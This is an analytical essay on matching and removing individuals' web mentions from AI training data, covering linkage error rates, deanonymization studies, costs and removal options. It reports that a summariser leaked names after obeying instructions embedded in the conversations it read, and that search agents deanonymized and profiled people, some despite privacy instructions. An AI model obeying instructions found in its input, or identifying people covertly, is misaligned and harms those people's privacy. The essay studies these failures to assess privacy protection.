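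An opt-out system could repeat these patterns. Someone who changed their name to escape a violent partner may have an unusually strong reason to opt out, but their old records would be especially hard to match. Listing former names and alternative spellings would help, but each extra name would increase the chance of matching a stranger. The developer would also have to ask requesters for their ethnicity or gender to find out whether the system worked less well for some groups.

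### What carries over to web pages

The arithmetic works for any kind of evidence. With the values used above, a newspaper's "Dr Helen Marsh, 41" agrees on surname, first name and approximate birth year, so it has a 6% chance of referring to the right Helen Marsh. For the forum post's "Helen", the chance is about 1 in a million. A human reader would do better by noticing that the news story is about a flood and the forum post mentions a river lab. To use such clues, a matcher would need to know how often they occur by chance, and web pages don't record them in a field. Language models can pick up these clues, but none of these linkage studies tested that.

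Error rates from census or hospital records don't transfer directly to the web. Bailey and colleagues caution against generalising even from one historical dataset to another. A developer might do better than the census programs because a living requester can supply exact dates, past employers and former addresses, or worse because most web pages contain few of these details.

It also helps census programs that a person should appear only once in each census. If two entries fit equally well, at least one must be wrong, so the program can discard both. Helen may have hundreds of mentions, so two pages that fit equally well could both be hers. Discarding them could miss two true matches, and accepting them could delete a stranger's page.

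Linking more than two lists can produce contradictory matches. Sadinle, Hall and Fienberg, in *Approaches to Multiple Record Linkage*, note that people usually compare such lists two at a time and then settle the contradictions in an ad hoc way. For example, a program might match Helen's staff page to the flood story and the flood story to a list of race results, but decide that the staff page and the race results are about different people. At least one of these decisions must be wrong, and there could be a very large number of such conflicts on the web.

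One matched mention can also help the developer identify others. Once the developer has matched the staff page, it knows that Helen is a hydrologist and can use this to recognise the flood story. But a wrong match can lead to more wrong matches in the same way. If the developer accepts a page about the marathon runner, it may start treating race results as evidence that a page is about Helen and accept more of the runner's pages.

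Copies also make the error rates harder to interpret. If 50 sites repost the flood story, they add 50 mentions of Helen but no new evidence about who she is. A matcher that rejects one copy will probably reject them all, so a single mistake could lower her recall a lot. Two people could therefore get very different results from the same matcher, and its average recall would not show the difference.

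## Finding a person in free text

Because web pages don't have separate fields for a surname or a town, a developer looking for Helen Marsh in crawled text has to take some steps that a record linkage program can skip:

1. Recognise which words are people's names.
2. Gather the passages that might be about her.
3. Work out what each passage reveals about the person, such as an age or an employer.
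4. Decide whether those details fit the ones Helen supplied.

A mention that the developer loses at an early step won't reappear later. If each of the first three steps kept 90% of the mentions of Helen, about 73% would reach the fourth.

### Recognising a name

The developer can search for "Helen Marsh" without special software, but a search for "Marsh" alone would also return many pages about wetlands. Software that recognises names helps find mentions that give only a surname, a misspelling or a nickname. The developer would also need this software to index everyone in the dataset before any requests arrived.

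*Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2026) tested this step on more than 12,000 real but unusual names. Each differs by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. The surname Adomite, for example, is one letter away from the mineral adamite. The researchers put each name into five short passages that could describe either a person or a thing, such as one about finding "traces of Adomite" at a work site.

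All but one of the 12 language models tested found at least 96% of a comparison set of popular American first names. Recall on the unusual names ranged from 59% to 87%. GPT-5 found 72% of the unusual names overall but only 12% of those that resembled minerals. Most models also recognised at least 10% of the names in some passages but missed those same names in others. A matcher with this fault could remove one mention of a person and leave another.

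The test is deliberately hard. When 204 volunteers saw some of the names that models often got wrong, they identified 66% as people, compared with 97% of common names. Models have since improved, and in a later addition to the study, two versions of Gemini 3.0 found 92% to 93% of the unusual names and made no false detections.

A rare name therefore makes a match more certain, but software is less likely to recognize it as a name. An opt-out avoids part of this problem because the requester tells the developer what to look for. The developer would mainly miss someone called Adomite if it relied on an index of names it had built in advance.

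Usernames are harder to recognise. Pham and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on more than 4,000 Reddit usernames that look like ordinary phrases, such as "day-of-the-dog". It found 37% of them, compared with 87% of the usernames of Reddit's most active accounts.

Language models can also mistake instructions in the text they are reading for their own. The researchers demonstrated this with Clio, an Anthropic system that summarises conversations with Claude and is supposed to leave out names. They fed it simulated conversations in which a user asked for a paraphrase of a passage containing an unusual name. Clio's summaries included the name 3.9% of the time, and 18.2% of the time when the user also asked for the name to stay intact, apparently because the model applied that request to its own task. Web pages contain instructions too, so a model checking a page for mentions of Helen could make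 similar mistakes.

### Sorting pages by person

Suppose the developer has gathered every page that contains "Helen Marsh" and now has to separate the hydrologist's pages from the estate agent's. *The SemEval-2007 WePS Evaluation* (Artiles, Gonzalo and Sekine, 2007) describes a competition on almost exactly this problem. WePS stands for Web People Search. The organisers downloaded about 100 search results for each of 30 names, and 16 teams wrote programs to group the pages by person.

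Human annotators had already grouped the pages by person. They found an average of 46 people per name, from one for Dekang Lin to 91 for William Dickson. They also set aside about 15 pages per name, often because the page had too little information to tell which person it was about. Those pages didn't count towards the programs' scores, but a developer would have to decide whether to delete them.

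The organisers scored each program on two measures that resemble precision and recall. Purity is high if each group contains pages about only one person, and inverse purity is high if each person's pages end up in the same group. The best program scored 0.72 for purity and 0.88 for inverse purity. Nine of the sixteen teams did worse overall than a trivial rule that put every page in its own group. The rule did well because so many people appeared on only one page. A program has no other page about that person to compare it with, whereas a developer handling an opt-out at least has the requester's details.

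The organisers chose their practice and test names in similar ways, but the practice names were shared by an average of only 11 people each. They warned that a system that did well on their test might not be reliable in open search. A developer that measured its matcher's accuracy on a few dozen names would have the same problem.

There were three of these campaigns. Researchers can also use the data from Artiles's *Web People Search (WePS)* to test attribute extraction, which means pulling biographical details from a page. This corresponds to the third step in Helen's case.

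### Linking names to a database

An entity linker matches each name in a text to an entry in a database such as Wikipedia or Wikidata, which can avoid the need to group pages from scratch. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) did this for 2.1 terabytes of training text to study how the number of documents about a fact affects what a model learns. They ran an existing linker, DBpedia Spotlight, over several datasets, including The Pile, and recorded which people, places and things each document mentioned. This took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

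With such an index, a developer could look up every document linked to Dante almost instantly. Kandpal and colleagues used theirs to find documents relevant to quiz questions. For a question about where Dante was born, they looked for documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. When they checked one document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

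That 60% doesn't measure the linker's precision at identifying people, because a document can mention the right Dante and the right Florence without discussing his birth. The check also didn't measure recall, so it doesn't show how many documents about Dante the linker missed.

For Helen, the larger problem is that Wikipedia has no article about her. A linker that can only choose from existing entries will either leave her name unlinked or link it to somebody better known.

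Linkers also struggle with people and things that do have entries but aren't well known. *Evaluation of LLMs on Long-tail Entity Linking in Historical Documents* (Boscariol, Bulla and colleagues, 2025) tested them on sentences from nineteenth-century music periodicals. A specialised linker found about 15% of the least-known entities, and the larger language models found less than 30%. The language models were older ones, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. In one case, two of them linked a small theatre in Genoa to the city's more famous opera house.

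More recent systems still have this weakness. *Think Before You Link* (Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig, 2026) studied passages in five Asian languages, each with a picture. The best existing system linked 81.1% of names correctly. Accuracy fell by 15 to 40 percentage points for the rarest 5% of entities, depending on which of 15 measures of rarity was used. These measures included page views and the number of facts in Wikidata.

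Pengpun and colleagues recovered some of this loss with a model that could search Wikipedia repeatedly and reason about what it found. For entities with articles in the fewest languages, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 63.9%. In 72% of the remaining errors, the search did not find the right article.

A linker would probably do worse with Helen than either study suggests. In the Asian-language test, every correct answer was the title of a Wikipedia article, and Boscariol and colleagues excluded entities without a database entry from their scores. Even the rarest 5% are therefore better documented than most private individuals.

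A developer could create an entry for Helen from the details in her request. This would give the linker a correct option, but the entry would be short unless she disclosed a lot, and linkers do worst on entries with little information.

### Matching people by what they write

Matching doesn't need a database entry if a model can compare two descriptions of a person directly. The best evidence that this works comes from research on whether AI can unmask anonymous accounts. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) started with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised what each user had written, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web.

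The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 people, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times and gave no answer for the rest, so its precision was 90%. Each search cost between $1 and $4, so searching for the 600,000 people who had signed up for DROP by late November would cost $0.6 million to $2.4 million. That would pay for identifying each person once, but not for finding all of their mentions.

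Results were weaker for other groups. Among 25 academics on Reddit, the agent identified 13 and got five wrong. Among 36 people who had discussed their careers there, it identified nine and got one wrong. The researchers suggest that many of the career posts were too generic to identify one person.

Another experiment in the same study is closer to an opt-out because it starts from a known person. The system received 987 LinkedIn profiles and had to find each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. It summarised each user's posts and used a numerical measure of similarity to choose 100 candidates. Language models then picked the most likely candidate, compared it with the LinkedIn profile and gave a confidence score. The researchers could raise precision, but lower recall, by accepting only matches above a certain score.

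| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older method, comparing listed traits | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Similarity search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Similarity search, then language models | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The older method adapts a well-known attack on anonymous Netflix film ratings. It compared 332 traits, such as employers, cities and programming languages, and gave more weight to rare ones, much as match weights do in record linkage. It failed even though a language model had extracted the traits from the forum posts. Most of the gain at 99% precision came from having models read the shortlisted candidates. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because elsewhere the study reports a recall of 33.0%, not 45.1%, for the same number of candidates at the same precision.

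### Larger crowds and missing people

The 89,000 candidates are few compared with the number of people on the web, so Lermen and colleagues measured how recall changed with the number of candidates and extrapolated to larger numbers they couldn't test.

| Number of candidates | Recall with language models | Recall with similarity search alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
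| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |
| 1 million (extrapolated) | 45.1% | 12.1% |
| 100 million (extrapolated) | 27.4% | 0% |

All these figures are for 90% precision. With language models, each tenfold increase in candidates lowers recall by about nine percentage points. The last row is for a candidate pool more than a thousand times the size of any the researchers tested, so it is little more than a guess.

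Every person in these tests had an account to find, whereas most opt-out searches through a batch of pages should find nothing. The researchers tested searches with no match in a separate experiment on Reddit. They split each user's comments into an earlier and a later profile, at least a year apart, and had the system match the two. They also included about 5,000 earlier profiles whose later profiles were missing, so the correct response was no answer.

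Precision then depends on the share of searches that have a match to find, which they call *π*:

precision = *πR* / (*πR* + *πW* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

Here *R* is recall, *W* is the share of searches with a match that return the wrong person, and *F* is the share of searches without a match that return anyone at all. The researchers call *W* the "false match rate", a term that already had two other meanings.

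They report that the system could still reach about 9% recall at 90% precision when only one search in 10,000 had a match. In a million searches, 100 would have a match, and the system would find about nine of them. At 90% precision, it could make only one false match in those million searches.

A sample of 5,000 is too small to confirm such a low error rate. One mistake in 5,000 is 200 per million, which would cut precision to about 4%. The 9% result must therefore come from a setting so strict that the system made no mistakes on these profiles. But a system that made several hundred mistakes per million could also make none in 5,000 searches. The researchers note that their estimates vary a lot when matches are this rare. Their result makes it plausible that a few people remain easy to find among a very large number of others, but it doesn't establish how many strangers the system would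 wrongly match.

### Results from later in 2026

Wen and Li (2026) later tried this with less text in *AgentDoxx*, using 822 artificial interviews of about 800 words each. An AI model wrote the interviews, without stating names, from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. With web search, the best models named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews.

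When the right person appeared anywhere in the search results, the models identified them more than 88% of the time. The main difficulty was therefore finding the person, as it was for Pengpun and colleagues. A search for Helen's name would find her staff page immediately. The forum post is more of a problem because it is hard to find, even though someone who knew her story could recognise it fairly easily.

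Wen and Li also asked the models how confident they were. For six of the strongest setups, 18% to 45% of the suggested names were correct. Among high-confidence suggestions, 89% to 97% were correct. A developer could use a similar confidence filter to avoid deleting strangers' pages, although it would also discard some correct matches.

A confidence score that works in one setting may fail in another. When DeepSeek-V4 Flash could search the web, 99% of the answers in its highest confidence category were correct, compared with only 55% without search. A developer would need to test the scores on its own data before using them to decide what to delete.

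Language models can also identify people from very little evidence if it is neatly organised. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) revisited the Netflix ratings with samples of 1,000 users. Given only two of a user's ratings, with some of the scores and dates altered, GPT-5 found the right user 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the older method. However, 1,000 users is a small group to search, and a film title with a score and a date is much easier to compare than a forum comment.

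### Whole profiles and passing mentions

Lermen and colleagues matched people who had written a lot about themselves. In the Reddit experiment with split profiles, each half contained at least 100 comments. By contrast, most web pages about Helen contain only a sentence or two about her, written by somebody else.

One of their experiments shows how much this matters. They took 9,781 Reddit users who had discussed films in different communities and tried to match each user's posts in one community to the same user's posts in the others. The system could use only opinions about films. Recall at 90% precision depended heavily on how many films a user had mentioned in both places:

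| Films mentioned in both places | Recall |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% |
| 2 to 4 | 8.4% |
| 5 to 9 | 23.2% |
| 10 or more | 48.1% |

A passing mention of Helen is more like the first row than the last. A film is a weak clue because thousands of people may have seen it. "The river lab" would narrow the search much further, but many pages contain only one clue.

In other ways an opt-out is easier than these experiments. The researchers removed every name, but the staff page and the flood story both give Helen's. She can also tell the developer her old addresses and nicknames, while the people in the experiments gave no help. The published recall figures are therefore probably too low for pages that give her full name and too high for the forum post.

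The experiments also counted one match per person as a complete success. Helen may be mentioned hundreds of times, and finding her staff page doesn't remove the other mentions.

The people in the cross-platform tests may have been unusually easy to identify, because they had chosen to link their accounts publicly. Lermen and colleagues accept that this could inflate recall but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to other people, since a well-calibrated system would decline to answer when its confidence was low. This argument is weaker for passing mentions, because a short passage may contain nothing that rules out the wrong person, while a long profile is likely to include a conflicting detail, such as a different profession. The change in DeepSeek's confidence scores also gives reason to doubt that a system calibrated in one setting will stay calibrated in another.

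### A matcher is also a profiler

If a developer matched the forum post to Helen, it would link her full name to a health condition, which the post alone doesn't do. A system that could do this for anyone who asked to opt out could also do it for everyone else.

Building such a profile is already cheap. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the names and employers of 30 consenting computer scientists. The agent searched the web, used each new fact to plan its next search, and examined photographs. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it collected an average of 96 facts per person, and the researchers confirmed 93% of them. They put the cost at under $3 per person. Human experts found about 15 facts each, all correct.

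The researchers chose academics as a worst case because so much about them is public. The agent would probably learn less about most people, but Helen is an academic too. In a separate survey of 60 people by Chen and colleagues, participants considered it more invasive to combine facts from several sources than to infer them from one. An opt-out system that looks for every mention has to combine facts this way.

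A developer could reduce the intrusion by searching only for people who make a request, instead of indexing everyone in advance. This would still affect people who hadn't asked, because the matcher needs enough information about the estate agent and the marathon runner to distinguish them from Helen and reject their pages. Searching only on request is also less efficient, because the developer has to search the data again for each new batch, whereas an index like the one Kandpal and colleagues built can be used for any number of requests.

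Telling the model to respect people's privacy doesn't reliably stop it from identifying them. When Wen and Li gave their agents privacy instructions, the share of correct identifications in their test fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the responses that withheld the person's name, the agent had already found it during its search. A developer's matcher could gather information about a stranger and keep it in its logs, even if it never showed it to anyone.

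A narrower opt-out could cover only pages that contain the requester's name or an identifier they have supplied, without trying to link the requester to anonymous accounts or unnamed descriptions. This would protect people who use a pseudonym to avoid being identified. It would also leave the post about Helen's depression in the training data, unless she found it herself and sent the developer its URL.

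## Expected errors at web scale: a worked estimate

If a developer adopts the narrower opt-out and considers only pages that contain the requester's name, the outcome depends on the base rate, the matcher's recall and its false-positive rate. Error rates from other kinds of matching don't transfer directly to web pages, so an estimate has to use some assumed numbers.

Call the base rate *π*, recall *r* and the false-positive rate *f*. Out of all the candidate pages, the matcher correctly accepts a share *πr* and wrongly accepts a share (1 − *π*)*f*. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

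precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Lermen and colleagues' formula has an extra term because their system picks one account out of many and can pick the wrong one. A matcher for opt-outs classifies each page separately, so its formula doesn't need that term.

### A common name and a rare one

Assume that 10,000 pages contain the name "Helen Marsh" and that 50 of them are about the hydrologist, half as many as in the earlier example. The base rate is 0.5%. If the matcher has a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 1%, it finds 35 of Helen's pages, misses 15 and wrongly removes about 100 of the other 9,950, so its precision is 26%.

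Helen's colleague Ottilie Penhaligon, also fictional, has a much rarer name. Only 60 pages contain it, and 50 are about her. The same matcher again finds 35 of those 50 and misses 15. Because only ten pages are about strangers, it would wrongly remove about one page for every ten people in her position.

The developer could also skip the matching and remove every page that contains the name:

| Name | Method | Requester's pages removed | Requester's pages missed | Strangers' pages removed | Precision |
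|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Matcher, *f* = 1% | 35 | 15 | About 100 | 26% |
| Common | Matcher, *f* = 0.1% | 35 | 15 | About 10 | 78% |
| Common | Remove every page | 50 | 0 | 9,950 | 0.5% |
| Rare | Matcher, *f* = 1% | 35 | 15 | 0.1 on average | 99.7% |
| Rare | Remove every page | 50 | 0 | 10 | 83% |

For Ottilie, removing every page with her name is arguably better than matching, because it catches 15 more of her pages while deleting only ten strangers' pages. For Helen, the same rule would delete 199 strangers' pages for each of hers. A developer could therefore choose the method by how rare the name is. Neither method would find the forum post, which doesn't give Helen's surname.

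The 70% recall is higher than the 54% that Lermen and colleagues measured at 90% precision, but they had removed the names from the profiles. It is well below the 98.7% that Harron and colleagues achieved with hospital records. The false-positive rate is harder to justify, and it has a large effect on the result. Rearranging the formula gives the rate that a developer would need for a chosen precision:

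*f* = *r* × *π* / (1 − *π*) × (1 − precision) / precision

For 90% precision on Helen's name, *f* can be at most 0.04%, or four wrong removals among 9,950 pages. Showing that a matcher is this accurate would take a lot of work. If the developer labelled 10,000 strangers' pages by hand and found four errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.1%, giving a precision of about 97% to 78%.

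### The chance that something is left

Helen may care less about the percentage of pages removed than about whether any are left. If the matcher's decisions are independent, the chance that it finds all *n* of her pages is *r* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *rⁿ*. With 50 pages, even a high recall often leaves something behind:

| Recall | Average number of pages left | Chance that at least one is left |
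|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15 | Almost 100% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 92% |
| 98.7% | 0.65 | 48% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 5% |

So a matcher as good as the hospital system would have only about an even chance of removing all of Helen's pages. The more pages a person has, the lower that chance is. At 99% recall, someone with five pages has a 5% chance of having at least one left, and someone with 500 has a 99% chance.

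Web pages are often copies of each other, so the matcher's decisions aren't independent. Suppose Helen's 50 pages consist of ten different texts with five copies each, and the matcher treats all copies of a text alike. At 99% recall, the chance that at least one page is left falls from 39% to 10%. The average number of pages left is still 0.5, because each missed text leaves five pages. If all 50 pages were copies of one text, there would be a 1% chance that all of them stayed and a 99% chance that none did.

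Grouping copies before matching has a similar effect. The developer has to get ten decisions right instead of 50, and can put more effort into each. But a wrong decision about a stranger's page would delete every copy of it.

Errors can also be correlated without any copying. If Helen forgets to list her maiden name, the matcher will miss every page that uses it. A developer that tested its matcher only on people who had listed all their names would not notice this problem, and the recall it measured would overstate the matcher's recall for Helen.

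### A million requests

Now suppose that a million people opt out, each with 50 pages of their own, and that 100,000 of them have names as common as Helen's while the other 900,000 have names as rare as Ottilie's. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the matcher would correctly remove 35 million pages, miss 15 million and wrongly remove about 10 million. Its overall precision would be 78%, but requests from people with common names, 10% of the total, would cause 99% of the wrong removals.

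These totals count decisions, so a page that lists fifty runners could be counted several times. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) puts the nonprofit's latest snapshot at 2.14 billion pages. The 45 million removals would therefore affect at most about 2% of the pages in one crawl.

The developer couldn't afford to have a language model compare every page with every requester. That would take about two quadrillion comparisons and, at a fifth of a cent each, cost about $4 trillion. The developer would instead have to read each page once, record which people it mentions, and then compare requesters only with pages that contain their names.

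Curators already do something like the first step to judge the quality of training data. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) describes small language models that label web documents with 18 properties, such as topic and writing quality. The largest of these models labelled 27 documents a second on one Nvidia H100 chip, or a million in 10.3 hours. The researchers also labelled about 500 million documents in roughly three and a half hours on 3,936 older chips, close to the speed they had predicted from their benchmark.

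At the H100 speed, reading one Common Crawl snapshot would take about 22,000 chip-hours. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a transaction price of $2.74 an hour and a median advertised price of $3.53, so the snapshot would cost between $60,000 and $78,000 to read. If the developer paid Google to process the same number of tokens with its small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite model, it would cost about $1 million at the discounted batch price.

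Labelling also works on collections much larger than one snapshot. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), Essential AI labelled 23.6 billion documents with an even smaller model in about a week, using 512 AMD chips.

An opt-out would probably cost more per page than these projects, because listing every person with their job, age and town requires much longer output than the yes-or-no labels from Idahl's models. Those labels mark whether a page contains personal information, and the models' instructions distinguish passing references to public figures and academic authors from real privacy concerns. A developer that searched only the flagged pages might therefore skip Helen's staff page.

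In the second step, a more capable model compares each candidate page with the requester's details. The assumed mix of names produces about 1.05 billion comparisons. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* lists batch prices for Gemini 4 Hydrogen of $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens. If each comparison uses 2,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens, it costs about $0.0019. Checking Helen's 10,000 candidates would cost $19, and checking Ottilie's 60 would cost 11 cents.

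| Step | Measured or published | Assumed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read one crawl on rented chips | Number of pages, model speed, rental prices | Listing people takes no longer than labelling quality | $60,000–$78,000 |
| Read one crawl through Google | Number of pages, tokens per page, price | The same | About $1 million |
| Check candidates, with short answers | Price | Number of candidates, 100 tokens of output | About $2 million |
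| Check candidates, with more reasoning | Price | Number of candidates, 1,000 tokens of output | About $5.5 million |

So the whole job would cost roughly $2 to $7 per request. A developer's full archive is larger than one crawl. *Olmo 3* reports 12.8 billion documents after removing exact copies, about six times as many as in the August snapshot. If the number of candidates grew in proportion, the checks with short answers would cost about $12 million.

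The developer would also have to repeat some of the work for every new crawl. About a third of the pages in the August snapshot, 0.7 billion, had addresses that Common Crawl had never visited before. The other pages may have changed since the last visit, so the developer couldn't safely skip them all.

These sums are small compared with the cost of training a leading model, so computing cost is a weak reason for a large developer to refuse, though it could be a good one for a university group that publishes a dataset for free.

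Human review would be harder to provide. Checking all 45 million accepted pages would take about 100 people a full year at the rate research assistants managed with census records, which was four or five a minute. Reading a web page probably takes longer than comparing two census entries.

### Where to set the threshold

If a matcher's score is a reliable probability that a page is about the requester, the developer can set the threshold by a simple rule that minimises the expected harm. Let *M* be the harm of a missed match and *F* the harm of a wrong removal. The developer should remove the page if the probability is higher than:

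*F* / (*F* + *M*)

The threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally harmful, 10% if missing a page is nine times as bad as removing the wrong one, and 90% if removing the wrong page is nine times as bad as missing one.

Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts and found that raising precision from 90% to 99% lowered recall from 54% to 45%. For every 1,000 people, the stricter setting avoids about 56 wrong matches but misses 91 more correct ones. It is therefore better only if a wrong match does at least 1.6 times as much harm as a missed one.

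At 99% precision, recall was 45% when the model reasoned at length and 36% when it reasoned briefly. At 90% precision there was almost no difference, so a developer that chose a loose threshold could save money by having the model reason briefly.

The two harms are difficult to compare because they fall on different people. The requester bears the missed matches, but she can at least report the address of any page she knows of. Namesakes bear the wrong removals and are unlikely to find out. If the matcher wrongly removes 1% of strangers' pages at random, the estate agent loses almost nothing from one request. But if 20 other people called Helen Marsh opted out and the errors were independent, she would lose about 18% of her pages without making a request herself. The errors probably wouldn't be random, though. A second hydrologist called Helen Marsh could lose most of her pages after a single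 request, because her details would fit it almost as well.

Even if the match is correct, removing the flood story also removes the reporter's work and everything the story says about the flood. Some authors would be glad to have their work left out, while others want chatbots to be trained on it.

The developer loses little from wrong removals, since they affect a small share of its data. It may prefer a low threshold if it fears complaints from requesters, because namesakes are less likely to complain about removals they don't know about. But if nobody can check what it removed, it may prefer a high threshold, which means less work and lets it report high precision. Neither incentive gives it enough reason to consider the effect on namesakes.

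A single threshold for all pages would probably be a mistake. A missed match does far more harm if the page is about someone's depression than if it lists race results. Namesakes would also mind losing sensitive pages least, since another Helen Marsh would hardly object if a developer deleted a page about her own depression. Both are reasons for a low threshold for sensitive pages. Professional pages need a higher one, because the estate agent's listings may bring her clients.

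All of this assumes that the scores are reliable. Lermen and colleagues asked a model for its confidence and also tried a tournament, in which a model compared proposed matches two at a time to rank them from most to least plausible. The tournament greatly improved recall when they matched two halves of the same Reddit history. In the test with film opinions, it found only 3.6% of the matches at 90% precision, compared with 8.7% for stated confidence, although the tournament used a weaker model.

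A tournament also has the disadvantage, for opt-outs, of ranking one person's matches against another's. If the developer removed only the highest-ranked pages, whether Helen's staff page was removed would depend partly on who else had sent a request that month.

### Deleting a page or masking a passage

The developer could also mask the passage about the requester, by cutting it or replacing it with a placeholder, and keep the rest of the page. On a contact page listing 50 people, this would remove Helen's entry and leave the other 49. A wrong match would do less damage, since the estate agent would lose a sentence instead of a page.

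That changes the best threshold. Suppose deleting a stranger's page is as harmful as missing one of the requester's, so the developer deletes any page that is more than 50% likely to be about the requester. If masking does only a tenth as much harm to the stranger, the developer should mask any passage that is more than 9% likely to be about the requester. It would then catch more mentions of the requester.

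But masking requires the software to find every reference to Helen on a page, while deletion requires it to find only one. If a news story refers to her five times and the software recognises each reference with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, it has a 77% chance of masking them all. It would almost certainly recognise at least one, which is enough to delete the story. Some references, such as "she" or "the scientist", may also be hard to recognise.

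Masking the name alone may not hide who the passage is about. Lermen's agent could identify most of its Hacker News users without their names. If the flood story still described a 41-year-old hydrologist at a particular university, anyone who knew the department could identify her. The developer would have to mask the age, job and employer too, which might leave little of the passage.

Authors might object to masking more than to deletion, because the developer would be training on an altered version of their text. If it masked the name of the only expert in the flood story, the text would no longer show who gave the warning. Masking therefore suits lists and directories, where one entry can be masked without affecting the others. Deletion suits pages that are mainly about the requester, such as a profile or the friend's forum post, because masking would leave almost nothing worth keeping.

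## What removal achieves after a match

Suppose the matcher has correctly identified the flood story as a page about Helen Marsh. The developer can do five things with it:

| Action | What changes | When it takes effect | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the page | The developer's stored dataset | In models trained on that dataset afterwards | Existing models and other people's copies of the dataset |
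| Mask the passage | Part of the page in the stored dataset | The same | The same, plus anything the rest of the page reveals |
| Exclude it from the next training run | The selection of data for the next model | When the next model comes out | The stored dataset and existing models |
| Unlearn it | The parameters of an existing model | When the altered model replaces the old one | The dataset, older copies of the model and perhaps traces in the new one |
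| Suppress it in outputs | What a product shows its users | As soon as the filter is running | The dataset, the model and any product without the filter |

If the flood story is deleted and the next crawl collects it again, only a lasting exclusion list keeps it out of training.

None of these actions changes the web page, so a chatbot that searches the web can still read it and answer from it. Only suppression can prevent such an answer, and only if the filter also covers answers based on search results.

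Live search matters most for people like Helen, whom a model is unlikely to have learned much about in training. Kandpal and colleagues found that language models answered questions about rare facts poorly when they relied on training alone, but no longer did badly when given three Wikipedia paragraphs found by keyword search. A chatbot with web search could therefore describe Helen's job accurately even if its developer had removed every page about her from the training data.

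### How many documents a model needs

How much a missed match matters depends partly on how a model's knowledge varies with the number of relevant documents in its training data. Kandpal and colleagues used the entity-linking index described earlier to count the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM-176B, a large open model from 2022, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

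People who could read the background text did best on questions about the rarest facts, which suggests that these questions aren't simply harder. To test cause and effect, the researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a dataset of web text. They then chose 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted all the relevant documents and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions with few, the difference was small because the first model rarely answered correctly either.

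A real matcher would miss some documents. BLOOM's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points over three tenfold increases, or roughly 10 points each. Removing 90% of the documents is a tenfold decrease, so it should lower accuracy by about 10 points:

| Person | Documents about one fact | Left after removing 90% | Estimated accuracy before | Estimated accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 10,000 | 1,000 | 55% | 45% |
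| Locally known | 100 | 10 | 35% | 25% |
| Little known | 10 | 1 | 25% | 15% |

The last figure is the least certain because it extends the trend below 10 documents. With the 70% recall assumed in the worked estimate, accuracy would fall by only about 5 points. Even at 99% recall, a model would correctly answer about 35% of questions about the well-known person.

The estimate is rough because it compares different facts rather than the same fact before and after a partial removal. It also describes an old model. Larger models learn more from the same data. On the most common facts, BLOOM-176B was more than four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model. A current model might therefore need far fewer documents to learn a fact.

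Some facts about a person also appear in more documents than others. Of Helen's 50 pages, 40 might mention her job, while only the forum post mentions her depression. If the matcher misses that post, the model probably still won't learn to repeat it, unless other sites have copied it. But the post will be in the training data, which is what she objected to.

### Inserting biographies on purpose

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) generated biographies of fictional people, with details such as birthplace, university and email address, and inserted each one into a model's training data between 0 and 256 times. The models had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

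The researchers then asked the models to fill in a missing detail. When the prompt included the rest of the biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller dataset was almost always right about people whose biographies had appeared 16 times. It did much worse when the prompt gave only a name.

For a person with 256 copies in the training data, removing 90% would leave about 26, which is more than the 16 that were enough for near-perfect answers. Someone who already knew a lot about that person could probably still get the missing detail from the model. For a person with 16 copies, removing 90% would leave one or two. Partial removal may therefore protect people with few mentions better than people with many.

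The threshold of 16 copies doesn't apply directly to commercial models. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies had less effect in the larger dataset. If only the share of the data mattered, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would correspond to 2,400 copies in the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3. But Wei and colleagues also found that larger models memorise from fewer copies, so the actual threshold could be much lower.

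A model can learn the same facts from different wording. In another test, the researchers replaced the identical copies with paraphrases. At high numbers of copies, this made the 8-billion-parameter model better at picking the right detail given only the person's name. Removing only the exact copies of a matched page would therefore not be enough to keep a model from learning the facts.

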